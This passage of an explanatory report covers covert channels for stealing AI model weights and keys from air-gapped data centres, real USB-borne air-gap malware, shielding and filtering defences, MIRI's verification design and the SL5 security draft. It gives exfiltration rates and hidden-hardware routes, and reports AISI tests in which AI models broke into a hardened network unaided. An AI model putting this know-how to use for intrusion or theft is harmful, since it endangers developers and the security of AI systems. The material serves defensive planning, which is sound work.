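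Stolen insights are also less immediately useful than stolen weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a stolen model, but applying a stolen training method takes computing power, data and engineers. A capable rival can use the method in every later model, though, and a thief without those resources can sell it to someone who has them. The RAND researchers argue that this makes certain insights more valuable, in some respects, than any single model.

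A thief would usually have easier ways to get such secrets than a covert channel. The 20 experts the RAND researchers consulted were most worried about people, including employees who reveal too much in conversations or conference talks. Most of these leaks happen outside any air gap. Covert channels matter mainly for developers that have moved their research onto isolated computers, and those developers can't count on a channel's slowness to protect a short document.

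## From the laboratory to real sites and AI data centres

The experiments so far took place in laboratories and offices that the researchers controlled. In publicly documented attacks on air-gapped computers, the attackers moved data on USB drives rather than by light, sound or radio.

### What real attackers have used

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 publicly known malware frameworks for crossing air gaps. A framework is a set of malicious programs that work together, usually some on the isolated computer and some on a connected one. ESET included any malware with a covert offline link between an isolated computer and the attacker, which would cover links by sound or radio, but it found no confirmed or suspected case of either. All 17 frameworks used USB drives, targeted Windows and were used for espionage, even though some appeared 15 years apart.

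In most of the frameworks, malware first infects a computer with an internet connection, waits for somebody to plug in a USB drive and hides malicious code on it. When the drive is plugged into an isolated computer, the code runs, gathers files and hides them on the drive. The connected computer sends the files to the attacker when the drive comes back. About half of the frameworks could only send data out, and most of the others accepted only a few simple commands.

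A few frameworks involve no connected computer. In those cases, ESET infers that somebody at the site prepared the drive, ran the malware and took the results away. Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* (2026), published after a warning by the head of the Indian Air Force, covers the threat insiders pose to India's air-gapped defence networks.

One of the best-known cases is Agent.BTZ, which infected classified Pentagon networks around 2008, according to a Wired article that Ben-Gurion University reposted. Antipov (2026), in *Четырнадцать месяцев позора Пентагона после похода за флешками в соседний ларек*, traces the infection to flash drives from a nearby kiosk and says the episode lasted fourteen months. Wired calls the malware Russian, but ESET notes that experts disagree about whether it came from the espionage group Turla.

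Ramsay, a later example, had three versions dating from September 2019 to March 2020, according to Schneier's *Ramsay Malware*. The malware searched infected computers for Word, PDF and ZIP files and stored them in a hidden folder for attackers to retrieve later. Some versions also attached copies of themselves to every program on removable drives and shared network folders, which is probably how Ramsay crossed air gaps. Cybersecurity Help's *17 malicious frameworks target air-gapped networks for espionage* links Ramsay to DarkHotel, a state-backed group.

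Attackers have kept using the same method since. ESET later found that a group called GoldenJackal had targeted isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus from 2019, and at a government organisation in an EU country from May 2022 to March 2024. The group built a separate set of tools for each campaign. At the embassy, one program marked USB drives so that it could recognise those that had been in both a connected and an isolated computer.

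*APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and attributes to a group backed by North Korea. The malware hides the files on a USB drive and replaces them with shortcuts of the same names. Opening a shortcut on an isolated computer infects that computer, and the drive can then carry commands in and stolen files out. Park doesn't identify an air-gapped victim, so the evidence is limited to what the tools can do.

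Capacity alone could explain why attackers prefer USB drives. The North Korean malware infects only drives with at least 2 GB free, and sending 2 GB over a 1 kbit/s covert channel would take about six months.

### badBIOS

badBIOS is the best-known claim of a real attack through emanations. In October 2013 the security researcher Dragos Ruiu described malware that infected the BIOS, the built-in software that starts a computer, and communicated across air gaps through speakers and microphones. One outside analyst found the individual features plausible, and Hanspach and Goetz showed that laptops can exchange data this way.

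But Ruiu also published data from the affected machines, and the supposed signs of malware in it turned out to be normal. Nobody has confirmed that badBIOS existed.

### Unused or unnoticed?

The lack of confirmed cases could mean that emanations are impractical for real attackers, or that their use seldom comes to light.

ESET advises defenders to deal with USB techniques before methods that no publicly disclosed attack has used. The groups behind the 17 frameworks were well funded, and many worked for states. They could probably have built a radio or acoustic channel if they had needed one. ESET knows three of the frameworks only from Vault 7, a leak of CIA documents. A leak can reveal operations that no victim detected, but these three frameworks also used USB drives.

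However, the public record is a biased sample, because security companies find much of the malware they study through data that their software sends back from customers' computers, and isolated computers send none. ESET calls this a significant blind spot, and several frameworks were active for many years before anyone exposed them. Even in the GoldenJackal case, ESET inferred that a program had copied files from the embassy's isolated computers to the USB drives, but never found it.

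USB malware also tends to leave copies on connected computers, where security software can find them. Malware that sent its data by radio wouldn't need a connected computer at the site, and the receiver could be a phone that someone carries out.

Seventeen cases are also too few to rule out occasional use. If a tenth of all air-gap operations used emanations, and these were as likely to be discovered as the others, the chance of finding none among 17 would be 0.9¹⁷, or about 17%. If a third used emanations, the chance would be only 0.1%. The record therefore makes frequent use unlikely, but only if such operations are about as easy to discover as the USB ones. They are probably harder to discover, and governments have previously kept their work on emanations secret for decades.

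The most likely explanation is that attackers have rarely needed emanations, because their targets let USB drives in and out. This gives little reassurance to an AI developer that bans or carefully inspects drives, because its attackers would have more reason to try other methods.

There is even less public evidence about AI data centres. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an investigation by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Gladstone learned of one case of attackers stealing intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data centre, but the article doesn't give the method. Gladstone also concluded that neither AI developers nor their data centres could keep weights safe from states. A former OpenAI researcher told the firm about two weaknesses that could allow such a theft, one of which remained unfixed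 for months after someone reported it on OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated. An attacker who can exploit weaknesses like these may not need a covert channel.

### The cost of getting in

ESET attributes all the known frameworks to advanced persistent threats, groups with the money and patience for long operations, because breaking into an isolated network takes far more resources than breaking into a connected one. AI could reduce the resources needed for some of that work.

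The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI gave it only the goal of obtaining an administrator's password data from the research part of the network.

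The models started with a connection to the network, so this was not an air-gap crossing. The test also favoured the attacker. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse, nobody was defending the network, one important Windows protection was off, and a configuration mistake gave the models better access than AISI intended.

A model with these skills could help an attacker break into the connected computers where USB malware usually starts. Malware inside an isolated network normally has to follow built-in instructions, but a model could help it find its way around and choose what to send. The attacker would first have to get a capable model, and hardware powerful enough to run it, onto that network, though an AI developer's isolated network may already have both. AISI didn't test either use.

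### Consumer machines and stripped-down ones

Wired's article also includes an objection from Eran Tromer, who helped recover RSA keys from the sound of laptops. Tromer pointed out that Guri's team often tests consumer hardware, which is more vulnerable than the stripped-down machines organisations build for high-security work. Those machines may have no speakers, wireless hardware or unnecessary lights, and they may have added shielding.

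The objection is strong against channels that use parts a secure computer can do without, but weaker against those that use the processor, memory or power supply, because every working computer has them. Guri's team tested some of these channels on ordinary servers. PowerHammer, which sends data through the power cable, worked less well on a server than on a desktop, while ODINI, which uses magnetic fields, worked better on the server.

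A stripped-down machine therefore still emits signals, but the published speeds may not apply to it, especially if it has the shielding and filters that TEMPEST standards call for. Tromer accepted the broader conclusion, saying the team had made "a resounding case for the negative" on whether an air gap can stop deliberate exfiltration.

### From a desktop to an AI rack

An AI server rack lacks some of the parts that make a desktop computer leak, but it has many more of others.

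| | Office desktop | AI server rack | Evidence about the rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor and video cable | Nearly always | Usually none, or one shared screen | Inferred |
| Speakers | Common | Usually none | Inferred |
| Lights | A few | Dozens or more, sometimes behind a door | Inferred from tests on single cards, drives and small routers |
| Memory | A few channels | More channels, plus memory inside the AI chips' packages | Inferred from desktops |
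| Power cables | One | Several | Measured on a single server and on an enterprise rack, not an AI rack |
| Background noise | Low | Thousands of fans and similar machines | Researchers have recorded fan noise in server rooms, but only to estimate power use |
| Metal around the computer | A thin case | A case inside a rack, often with doors | Inferred |
| Distance to an outsider | Often a few metres | Often a long way, to the site's fence | Inferred |
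| Phones nearby | On most desks | Only those that technicians carry | Inferred |

MIRI expects radio emissions and signals in power lines to be the most serious channels for stock parts in a data centre. It bases this judgement on published studies and took no measurements in a working data centre.

**Metal doors.** A closed steel box would block the memory bus's radio signal, but an ordinary rack isn't sealed. Half a wavelength at 800 MHz is about 19 cm, and even a very narrow gap of that length can let radio out. The gap along the edge of a two-metre door is about ten times as long, and cables leaving the rack can also carry signals out. The protection could range from slight to very good, depending on how the rack is built.

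**Noise from other machines.** Suppose malware controls one of a thousand servers, all emitting equally strong signals in the same 10 MHz band at the same distance from the receiver. The signal-to-noise ratio would be about 0.001, which gives a theoretical maximum of 14 kbit/s by the Shannon–Hartley formula. At that rate, a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than a year to send, while a 256-bit key would take about a fiftieth of a second. Real malware would be much slower. However, malware on many servers might make them transmit together, turning some of the noise into signal.

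RAMBO's signal was 8 dB above the noise at seven metres, where it carried 100 bit/s. If its power fell with the square of the distance, it would be about 15 dB below the noise at a fence 100 metres away, and the channel's capacity would be about 65 times smaller. A similar system might carry one or two bits a second at that distance, ignoring the effects of the rack, the walls and the other servers. A large directional antenna could recover some of the loss. Even so, a receiver outside the fence looks far more useful for stealing keys than weights.

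An attacker can avoid the distance problem by using a receiver inside the building, such as a technician's phone. But the technician may spend only half an hour near a particular rack. At 1 bit/s, the phone would receive 1,800 bits in that time, or about seven 256-bit keys. Guri recommends keeping phones as far as possible from air-gapped computers, even if the phones are in Faraday bags. A data hall with few visitors can enforce this rule more easily than an office.

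The laboratory results therefore apply most directly to engineers' workstations, which may also be much closer to a window or a public area than the servers.

### Planted hardware

This comparison covers only attacks that use parts already in the computer, which were not designed as transmitters. Purpose-built hardware hidden in a rack could send data far faster. MIRI's May 2026 survey collects results from such hardware and gives MIRI's own estimates where it found no suitable experiment.

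Purpose-built ultrasonic devices can send data through air much faster than ordinary speakers. Jiang and Wright (2017) used such devices to send 800 kbit/s over 0.7 metres and 180 kbit/s over 6 metres. MOSQUITO, which used ordinary speakers, reached 166 bit/s at 3 metres. Much of the gain came from the wider frequency band of the purpose-built devices, which ran from 55 to 400 kHz.

Sound also travels well through metal, including metal that blocks radio. Lawry and colleagues (2013) sent 17.37 Mbit/s through 63.5 mm of steel, about twice TrojPix's peak speed. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in a different paper from the TrojPix one, sent 2 Mbit/s through 50 mm of aluminium. Pereira and colleagues (2023) sent 19.2 kbit/s through a harder path, two 5 mm steel plates with 100 mm of fluid between them.

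All three groups pressed their devices against clean, flat surfaces with gel in between, and the signal travelled only a few centimetres. These results suggest that a device on one side of a metal wall could communicate quickly with one on the other side. They are much weaker evidence that signals could travel metres through a rack's painted panels and bolted joints.

Cooling water offers two more paths, one of them for sound. In the closest experiment to this, Chakraborty and colleagues sent data at 4 Mbit/s through layers of steel, water and steel. Their signal travelled across the water, but a thief would need it to travel along the pipe. MIRI argues that water-filled pipes guide sound very well, but it found few good experiments.

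The water can also carry an electrical signal, and MIRI estimates a capacity of hundreds of kilobits per second or more. In its example, a two-metre column of water could carry 1.5 Mbit/s, although its bandwidth and noise figures give about 1.1 Mbit/s. MIRI describes this as an order-of-magnitude estimate that nobody has independently checked.

Estimating data rates over power cables takes less speculation, because commercial modems already send data through household wiring. MIRI treats several megabits per second as the minimum an attacker could achieve, whereas PowerHammer reached 1 kbit/s from an unmodified desktop.

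Optical fibre would be the fastest. A fibre can be less than a millimetre thick, so an attacker could hide one inside almost any solid object. Malicious hardware could also hide data in a fibre link the data centre already uses, for example by adding another colour of light or slightly changing the timing of the signal. MIRI gives no speed for a hidden fibre. Even a 100 Mbit/s link could carry a trillion-parameter model in under a day, and the ordinary optical transceivers in AI data centres send 200 or 400 Gbit/s.

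A fibre can also work as a microphone, because vibrations slightly change the light passing through it. Commercial equipment can detect vibrations up to 50 kHz along kilometres of fibre. MIRI combines this bandwidth with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 25 dB, inferred from another experiment, in which the sound source was two metres from the fibre. By the Shannon–Hartley formula, those figures give a limit of about 415 kbit/s. A transmitter touching the fibre would avoid about 30 dB of loss and raise the limit to roughly 900 kbit/s. MIRI expects megabits per second from better equipment but cites no test of this.

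| Path | Best result with stock parts | With purpose-built hardware | Time for 1 trillion parameters at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaudible sound in air | 166 bit/s at 3 m | 180 kbit/s at 6 m | 17 months |
| Sound through steel | – | 17.37 Mbit/s through 63.5 mm | 5 days |
| Sound through cooling water | – | 4 Mbit/s across steel and water | 23 days |
| Electrical signal in cooling water | – | Hundreds of kbit/s (estimate) | 10 months at 300 kbit/s |
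| Power cable | 1 kbit/s | Several Mbit/s (estimate) | 46 days at 2 Mbit/s |
| Hidden fibre | – | 100 Mbit/s (assumed) | 22 hours |

None of these results comes from a data centre. The hardware would also need power, access to the weights or to a computer that holds them, and a receiver.

Getting the hardware into place is the hardest part. In MIRI's scenario the adversary is the data centre's own operator, which can install any hardware it wants before the inspectors arrive. A thief who wants an AI developer's weights has to bribe or deceive somebody with access to the racks, or tamper with equipment before the developer buys it. A bribed technician may find it simpler to steal a drive than to install the hardware. Tampering with equipment needs no accomplice at the site, and according to Gladstone, many critical data-centre components come mostly or entirely from China. A state with influence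 over a supplier might therefore be able to plant hardware that gives it an opportunity malware alone would not.

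## Shielding, filtering, jamming and inspection

Stolen data gets out only if the signal reaches a receiver and stands out from the noise there. A defender can weaken the signal on its way, add noise, keep receivers out, or search for the transmission and the equipment behind it. No single defence closes every channel, so secure sites use several defences together.

### Decibels

Engineers measure most of these defences in decibels. The attenuation of a wall, the amount by which it weakens a signal, is

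A = 10 · log₁₀(P₁/P₂)

where P₁ is the power that would arrive without the wall and P₂ is the power that arrives with it. An attenuation of 3 dB halves the power, 10 dB leaves a tenth, 20 dB a hundredth and 100 dB one ten-billionth. Decibels add up, so a 10 dB wall and a 20 dB metal case together give 30 dB, which leaves a thousandth. Subtracting the total from the signal-to-noise ratio gives the new ratio, and a negative result means that the signal is weaker than the noise.

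MIRI's figure of −62 dB for holding a 1 GHz channel to 1 kbit/s comes from rearranging the Shannon–Hartley formula:

S/N = 2^(C/B) − 1

Here C/B is 1,000 divided by a billion, or 0.000001. S/N is then about 0.0000007, which is −62 dB. At such low levels capacity is proportional to signal power, so each further 10 dB reduction in signal power cuts the maximum data rate to a tenth. Sending a 256-bit key takes a quarter of a second at 1 kbit/s, and making it take three days would require a further 60 dB reduction.

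### Distance and separation

In open space, a radio signal weakens by 20 dB when the distance increases tenfold. The near-field magnetic signals from a processor weaken by 60 dB over the same increase, so distance is the best defence against them. NATO's TEMPEST standards set three levels for equipment, based on the size of the guarded zone around it. The strictest level assumes an attacker could get within about a metre. The other two assume the attacker is kept 20 metres or 100 metres away, or that walls weaken the signal as much as that distance would.

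Distance doesn't help against a phone inside the zone, and it helps little against a probe on the power line, because signals in wires fade slowly. Keeping attackers at a distance also takes land and guards. Sun and colleagues, whose video-cable signals travelled more than 100 metres, argue that isolation zones must now be larger. They add that only a few highly secret users, such as armed forces, can afford large shielded areas.

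Guri also recommends red-black separation, which means keeping equipment that handles unencrypted secrets (red) away from equipment that doesn't (black). Without it, a red cable can induce a faint copy of its signal in a nearby telephone or network line, which carries it out of the building. Separation also removes some convenient receivers, such as an internet-connected computer on the same desk as an isolated one. It doesn't stop radio, light or sound from reaching a receiver elsewhere, and it requires extra floor space and duplicate equipment.

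In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2* describes sites that filter every power cable but leave data cables unfiltered because they come up through the floor, even though a conductor can carry a signal out wherever it enters the room.

### Metal enclosures

By MIRI's figures, a seamless steel sheet a millimetre thick would weaken radio signals at 800 MHz by more than 1,200 dB. Real shielded rooms weaken them by about 100 dB, because the signals escape through seams, doors and openings.

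NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994) requires tests around the whole door frame, at air ducts and filters, and at every accessible joint. The lowest attenuation measured counts as the attenuation of the whole enclosure. The enclosure must keep its performance for at least five years without anyone retightening its bolts.

A manufacturer's data sheet, ETS-Lindgren's *Series 81 Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosure* (2026), lists 110 dB of attenuation for radio waves from 30 MHz to 1 GHz. For magnetic fields it lists 100 dB at 100 kHz, 56 dB at 14 kHz and only 20 dB at 1 kHz, so such a room may barely weaken ODINI's low-frequency magnetic signals.

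An ordinary secure room has much weaker shielding. The In Compliance Magazine article *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* explains that the US government's usual guidance for rooms that hold classified intelligence calls for at most a layer of foil in the walls. NSA's specification requires metal on all six sides, plus special doors, filters and treated openings.

Part 2 of the article compares measurements from one room of each kind. The ordinary room had better doors, filters and pipe openings than the guidance asks for, but its attenuation was lower by an average of at least 55 dB, and by up to 80 dB. It had windows, and its foil was a weaker shield. In rooms like this, screws through the plasterboard and rods that hang pipes from the ceiling can also pierce the shielding in hundreds of places. The comparison is a little unfair, since the project had asked for only 10 to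 30 dB.

TrojPix, the fastest of the video-cable attacks, illustrates the effect of those 55 dB. For a receiver 20 metres away and a 10 MHz band, its theoretical limits would be as follows.

| Attenuation | Signal-to-noise ratio | Highest possible rate | 256-bit key | 70 billion parameters at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 dB | 52 Mbit/s | Under 1 ms | 3 hours |
| 45 dB | −29.5 dB | 16 kbit/s | 0.02 s | 13 months |
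| 100 dB | −84.5 dB | 0.05 bit/s | 83 minutes | Over 300,000 years |

A 100 dB room would very probably stop TrojPix altogether. A 45 dB room would protect the weights fairly well but not the key.

Shielded rooms are awkward to use. According to In Compliance Magazine, no door on the market blocks both sound and radio well enough for rooms with the strictest requirements, so builders fit two doors, one behind the other. During the Cold War, American officials working abroad called some of their shielded rooms "meat lockers" and sometimes left the doors open.

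Shielding may also fail against an attacker who transmits radio signals at the computer. In *ShieldBypass*, Awal and Rahman (2026) covered a processor with three kinds of shielding material and ran three programs on it: one that idled, one that blinked a light and one that did heavy arithmetic. With the shields in place, they could no longer distinguish the programs well by the processor's own emissions. But they could still do so by aiming radio signals at the processor, at frequencies that the shields blocked less well, and measuring the reflections.

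This result is a reason to doubt thin shields over chips, but not shielded rooms. The probe was just outside the shield, and telling three very different programs apart is far easier than reading a key. *Talking to the Airgap* (2025), which describes radio signals sent into devices that have no radio, found that shielding helped in a test on one circuit board. It also notes that robust shielding is hard to achieve in practice, because somebody has to test every path a signal could enter through.

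### Power filters and optical fibre

A power-line filter, fitted where the cable enters the enclosure, lets the low-frequency mains current through and blocks higher-frequency signals. NSA's specification requires the filter to weaken signals from 1 kHz to 10 GHz by at least 100 dB and to lower the supply voltage by no more than 2%.

MIRI explains that a practical filter must pass frequencies up to at least ten times the mains frequency, or about 600 Hz, to avoid wasting power. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, a 600 Hz band could carry up to 4 kbit/s. Filters therefore work well against fast hidden modems but can still pass signals from malware that slowly varies a computer's workload.

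Optical fibre doesn't radiate radio waves or carry stray currents, because glass doesn't conduct electricity. It can enter a shielded room through a narrow metal tube, which blocks radio waves longer than about twice the tube's width. *In Compliance Magazine* recommends fibre as a cheaper alternative to filtering copper data lines.

Zhang and colleagues, who built TrojPix, also prefer fibre video links to extra shielding or jamming. They suggest wireless links too, but these would be a strange choice for an air-gapped site because they broadcast the picture. The electronics at each end of a fibre link can still leak.

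Ordinary telecom fibre can work as a microphone, as Zhang, Fang and colleagues showed in *Hiding an Ear in Plain Sight* (2026). Malicious hardware can also hide data in the light that fibre carries. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway on the fibre links of an AI data centre that would erase data hidden in the timing and shape of the light pulses and in the labels attached to each packet.

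### Removing transmitters and banning receivers

Removing speakers and covering indicator lights is cheap and blocks the channels that use them, but it does not block channels that use fans, power supplies or memory. Guri notes that such measures remove functions people want, such as sound, and considers them impractical for wide use. The objection is weaker for servers, because people use them over the network.

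A ban on personal devices removes potential receivers. It works against several channels at once, because a phone has a camera, a microphone, a magnetic sensor and sometimes an FM radio. The ban has to cover watches too, since *SmartAttack* (2025) describes an attack that uses a smartwatch as the receiver. It doesn't prevent reception by antennas outside the building, security cameras or infected computers nearby. It also requires lockers, searches and staff who accept being out of reach at work.

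### Noise and monitoring

Raising the noise by 20 dB reduces capacity as much as weakening the signal by 20 dB. The noise must be unpredictable, or the receiver could subtract it. Jamming a wide band in the open is rarely practical. Sun and colleagues point out that it would disrupt Wi-Fi, other people's LoRa networks and wireless medical devices, and that malware could move to a frequency the jammer doesn't cover. If the jammer is inside a metal enclosure, the shield keeps most of the noise from reaching the neighbours.

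A site can also listen for signals that shouldn't be there, but this tends to produce false alarms, because every computer and screen in the area gives off radio waves. A monitor that checks the spectrum once a second and makes one mistake in a million checks would raise about 30 false alarms a year. Signals that copy an existing standard are even harder to recognise. TEMPEST-LoRa's transmissions resemble those of ordinary LoRa devices, though Sun and colleagues think small differences in the waveform could distinguish them. A site that allows no LoRa devices could treat any such signal as suspect.

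Software can look for suspicious workloads, such as regular bursts of memory traffic. Guri considers this approach fundamentally weak because malware with high privileges can bypass the detector.

### MIRI's design for an AI data centre

MIRI's proposal combines most of these defences. It cites tests in which some enclosures built to NSA's specification attenuated signals by about 100 dB between 100 MHz and 10 GHz. The −62 dB in the earlier example is the signal-to-noise ratio at the receiver after all losses, so a 100 dB enclosure achieves it only if the signal would be no more than 38 dB above the noise without the enclosure. A purpose-built transmitter hidden in a rack might exceed that.

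Shielding an AI rack to 100 dB would also be difficult. The rack needs strong cooling airflow, thick power cables and many optical links, and each requires an opening in the shield. Metal honeycomb, a panel of narrow tubes side by side, can block radio while letting air through, but it has to fit tightly and it restricts the airflow.

The power cables are the hardest to protect. MIRI counts 64 of them for a group of eight racks. If each had a filter that passed frequencies up to 10 kHz, together they could leak between 640 kbit/s and 4.3 Mbit/s, depending on the noise. At the higher rate, a 70-billion-parameter model would take a day and a half to leak.

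MIRI therefore doesn't rely on a near-perfect enclosure. Its example protects a group of eight NVIDIA racks, worth about $32 million, with several cheaper layers:

- **Radio.** A sheet-metal enclosure surrounds the group, and air, water and cables enter through ducts with at least two right-angle bends. Metal sheets separate the racks, jammers inside the enclosure raise the noise, and antennas listen for hidden transmissions.
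- **Power.** Each cable has a filter, and a device adds noise in the low frequencies that the filter must let through. MIRI expects this to limit each cable to tens of bits per second. At 30 bit/s, the 64 cables would still leak about 2 kbit/s between them.
- **Sound.** Air gaps and soft mountings stop vibrations from passing between racks and into the floor. A single metal panel weakens ultrasound in air by about 88 dB.
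- **Cooling water.** The water falls through air inside a transparent, earthed tank, which breaks the path for sound and would expose a hidden cable.
- **Optical fibre.** Trusted equipment converts the light to an electrical signal and back, so that no light from the operator's own hardware leaves the enclosure.
- **The floor.** A plate of tempered glass under each rack shatters if somebody drills up from a tunnel.

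The antennas have to detect hidden transmitters despite the jamming. One method is to pause the jammer at moments the attacker can't predict, too briefly for a hidden transmitter to react. The other is to run the jammer continuously and have the sensor subtract its noise, which is known exactly. Ordinary radios have suppressed a known jamming signal by 39 dB this way.

Guards control who enters, and inspectors check hardware at random. The inspectors can test an enclosure for leaks, X-ray components and compare them with known-good parts, or take a server apart.

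MIRI estimates that the materials would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks, assuming mass production for data centres worldwide. Much of the uncertainty comes from the power filters, which manufacturers now build largely by hand, to order. Fibre conversion could also cost more. For a group that only runs finished models, MIRI estimates the cost of conversion as that of a few transceivers. For a group that trains large models, it estimates a single-digit percentage of the servers' cost, which alone would exceed the whole materials estimate.

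The estimate also leaves out the cost of guards and inspections. Destroying ten racks to search them would cost about $40 million, enough to buy protective materials for more than 2,000 racks even at the top of MIRI's range. In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya wants the whole verification system to cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, as much as the hardware it monitors. The cost of guards and inspections may determine whether the system meets that target.

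Nobody has built or tested the design, which came from three weeks of research. MIRI expects that governments would want to build a prototype and try to defeat it before trusting the design.

### Treaty cheats and thieves

In MIRI's treaty setting, the data centre's operator wants to break the rules undetected. Cankaya explains that such an adversary stops cheating when the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If that loss is 100 times the gain, a chance of detection above 1% is enough. One discovery can therefore defeat the operator, even if many earlier transmissions went unnoticed.

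A thief may not mind being discovered once the data has been copied out. A foreign intelligence service might lose some malware and one agent but still have the model. An alarm is therefore useful to a developer mainly if it comes early enough to stop the transfer, which is realistic for weights but not for a key.

Random inspection is also less effective against theft than against secret training. If inspectors always detect hidden hardware in the racks they check, their chance of finding any is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the share of racks with hidden hardware and n is the number of racks checked. An operator running a large secret training job might have to alter 50 racks out of 1,000, and checking 60 at random would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. A thief needs to alter only one rack, which the same number of checks would find 6% of the time.

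Other parts of the design carry over well, because metal, filters and noise reduce the channel's capacity whoever is sending. Unlike a treaty inspector, a developer also owns the building, chooses the hardware and doesn't have to assume that the whole organisation is working against it, although individual employees might be.

False alarms are also easier for a developer to handle than for inspectors enforcing an agreement. Cankaya worries that an agreement could collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as a violation, and that a cheat could pass off real violations as faults. A developer can disconnect a suspicious server and investigate it without having to prove anyone's guilt. But idle AI hardware is expensive, and frequent false alarms would tempt staff to ignore the alarms.

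MIRI's tolerance of leaks of a few kilobits per second is the part of its approach that applies least well to a developer. A developer could accept such a leak from its AI racks if the keys never left protected hardware, but not from computers that hold research secrets.

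## What weight-security standards ask for

MIRI designed its defences for inspectors who don't trust a data centre's owner. Several organisations have published designs and draft standards, most of them in 2026, for developers that want to protect their own models. Some of these documents cover emanations in detail, while others don't mention them.

### RAND's five levels

Most of this work uses a scale that RAND (2024) introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report sorts attackers into five categories by skill and resources and describes the security a developer would need against each. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including national-security officials and senior security staff at AI companies.

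| Level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading institutions, such as states' intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

RAND also estimated how feasible each of 38 attack methods would be for each category of attacker. The methods include side-channel attacks through leaked emanations and attacks on air-gapped networks. For a few advanced methods that some states use, RAND accepted several experts' testimony that real attacks had happened, in place of a public case.

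The report assumes that the weights of leading models take up terabytes, which makes theft easier to notice or prevent. It also assumes that customers need constant online access to the models, which limits how far a developer can isolate them. For the highest security level, RAND nevertheless recommends completely isolated networks for training and research, and physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world.

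### The SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is turning the highest level into a detailed standard. It published a preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The group wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings and new security features in AI chips.

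The assumed attacker is an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public research. It has several years, up to $1 billion and state backing. A developer preparing for this attacker should treat the published covert-channel speeds as the minimum it could achieve.

The main example is a developer close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a developer to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. An air gap would then be more practical, because the developer could give up the constant online access that RAND assumed in 2024.

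The draft describes two layers of isolation. The outer one, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any external network. It can span several sites, including offices, joined by encrypted links. Each link passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. This air gap is looser than the one Shirey defines, because encrypted data leaves the building by cable.

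This network contains Weight Enclaves, smaller isolated networks for the computers that work directly with the weights. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. The computers run only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. Programmers can't write and run code interactively in an enclave, and experiments that AI models design run in the outer network. Malware for a covert channel would therefore have to get through the testing, exploit a flaw in approved software or arrive hidden in hardware.

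All equipment on the SL5 Network must be in Red Zones, rooms that follow a suitable subset of the US government's rules for storing classified intelligence. Several of the requirements would block channels from earlier sections:

- **Light.** Red Zones have no windows unless safety codes require them, and those windows must block light and radio.
- **Sound.** The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that muffles sound.
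- **Radio.** Shielding surrounds the room, and the computers in Weight Enclaves also have shielded racks that meet NSA's specification for enclosures.
- **Power lines.** Dedicated equipment conditions the power supply so that nobody can read signals from it.
- **Receivers.** Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

The ban on cameras also removes the fixed security camera that could record a rack's lights for months.

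The AI chips must store their keys in protected hardware that the server's main processor can't read, and decrypt the weights only inside the chip. Malware on the main processor would then have neither the keys nor readable weights to transmit. This is a form of confidential computing, in which hardware isolates data while a program uses it. The security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, says the report strongly recommends confidential computing for SL4 and SL5.

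Current chips don't fully meet these requirements. In NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation still depends partly on the server's main processor. Chip makers also assume, in the protection they offer, that nobody will physically attack the hardware, but an SL5 attacker might.

### How much shielding?

The draft leaves open which TEMPEST zone should apply to Red Zones. The answer depends on how close an eavesdropper could get. The Congressional Research Service describes the traditional alternative to shielding as a safe zone of "many hundreds of feet" around the equipment. A rural data centre might have that much land, but the draft also allows offices in cities such as San Francisco, where a stranger could rent the room next door. These offices would contain the kinds of workstations and video cables that produced the fastest results in the radio experiments.

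Thiergart and colleagues are also undecided about the shielded racks. They require NSA's full specification in the main text, but in an appendix they ask for comments on whether a lower standard would be enough. That depends on what the developer wants to protect. In the earlier TrojPix example, 45 dB of shielding would protect large models fairly well but not keys.

The draft lets a developer's own head of security certify a Red Zone, but Thiergart and colleagues question whether this gives as much assurance as government accreditation. The concern applies strongly to shielding, because one badly fitted door can undo most of its effect without people in the room noticing.

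### Setting the outbound cap

The SL5 draft requires hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave each Weight Enclave. The cap doesn't rely on alarms or on identifying suspicious traffic, so it works even if nobody notices the theft.

The developer can find the cap by rearranging the earlier formula for the length of a theft:

R = S / T

where R is the highest permitted rate, S is the size of the stolen file and T is the shortest acceptable time for a theft.

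The draft gives no figures for R or T. For a model with a trillion parameters, the formula gives the following caps.

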